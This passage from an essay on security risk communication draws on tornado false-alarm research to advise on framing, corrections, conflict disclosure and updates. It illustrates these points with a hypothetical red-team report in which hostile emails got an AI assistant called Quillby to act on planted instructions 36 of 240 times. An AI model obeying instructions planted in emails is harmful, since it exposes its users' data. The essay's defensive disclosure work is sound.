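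Weather researchers call this the cry wolf effect. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so few people would still take shelter if the effect were always strong. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States. Neither the share of false alarms in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether people took protective action.

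However, the evidence is mixed. Lim and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of what they had done, but they also cite an analysis of casualties, which found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after allowing for tornado strength and warning time. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, both very high and very low false alarm rates led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Security managers are therefore right to fear constant false alarms, but one more or one fewer probably makes little difference.

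People may also tire of security warnings faster than tornado warnings. Taking shelter takes minutes, while replacing an AI product may take months, and people can't see an attack coming the way they can see a tornado.

A demonstration that no criminal ever copies is a false alarm only if somebody predicted that criminals would copy it. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, a paper on volcano warnings, argues that people stop responding mainly when they understand alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It suggests presenting alerts as signs of higher risk. Bolton and Katok similarly found that players lost faith more readily in firm advice than in probabilities. A measured result such as "36 of 240 attempts" will still be true if nothing happens for a year, when a claim like "No business that uses AI is safe" would look foolish.

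### Corrections

Explaining a mistake can limit the damage. People usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was a false alarm, according to Mackie (2023) in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London. By contrast, she says, repeated false alarms can make warnings less effective over time.

A correction should therefore explain the cause as well as the error. If Tarn discovered that its software had counted six failed attempts as successes, it could write: "We reported 36 successes in 240 attempts. The correct number is 30, because our software counted links that Quillby wrote but did not open. Our advice has not changed." It should put the dated correction at the top of the original page and send it to everyone who received the press release. If the headline contains the error, Tarn has to change that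 too, because many people will read only the headline.

### Conflicts of interest

ICD 203 tells analysts to describe a source's access to the facts, its motives and its possible bias. Readers of a security report need the same information, close to the main claim. Tarn might write: "Tarn sells protection for AI assistants. Quillby's maker did not pay for this test, but it read a draft and asked us to remove one technical detail, which we did."

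A disclosure like this helps readers see what to check, without making the result less reliable. Forrester points out that AI companies design their misuse reports to show that they detected the activity, stopped it and added protections against a repeat, so readers should expect these reports to favour cases that ended well. A company could correct for this by publishing how many cases it investigated and how many it discovered only after the damage was done.

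### When attacks appear

A statement that nobody has found an attack in the wild needs an end date, because a new discovery could make it false at any time. ICD 203 calls for analysts to identify in advance what would change their judgement, and to explain any change. Tarn could promise to update its report if a customer found a real email with such instructions, if an attacker obtained data, or if the maker released another fix.

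Suppose that in January the maker finds hostile emails at three Quillby customers, all of whom had installed version 3.3 and none of whom lost data. Tarn should replace the sentence about the search with "On 14 January the maker reported attempts against three customers. It found no stolen data." Tarn should also move its advice to the top, because customers who still use version 3.2 now face a known attacker. Labels such as those in CVSS, SSVC and ATLAS may also need to change.

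The success rate should stay at 36 of 240, because three real attempts don't measure how often the attack works in a laboratory. They also don't justify calling the attack "widespread". If an attacker later steals files from one customer, Tarn can report one known victim, and should say whether the investigators traced the theft to the email or only found evidence of both on the same system.
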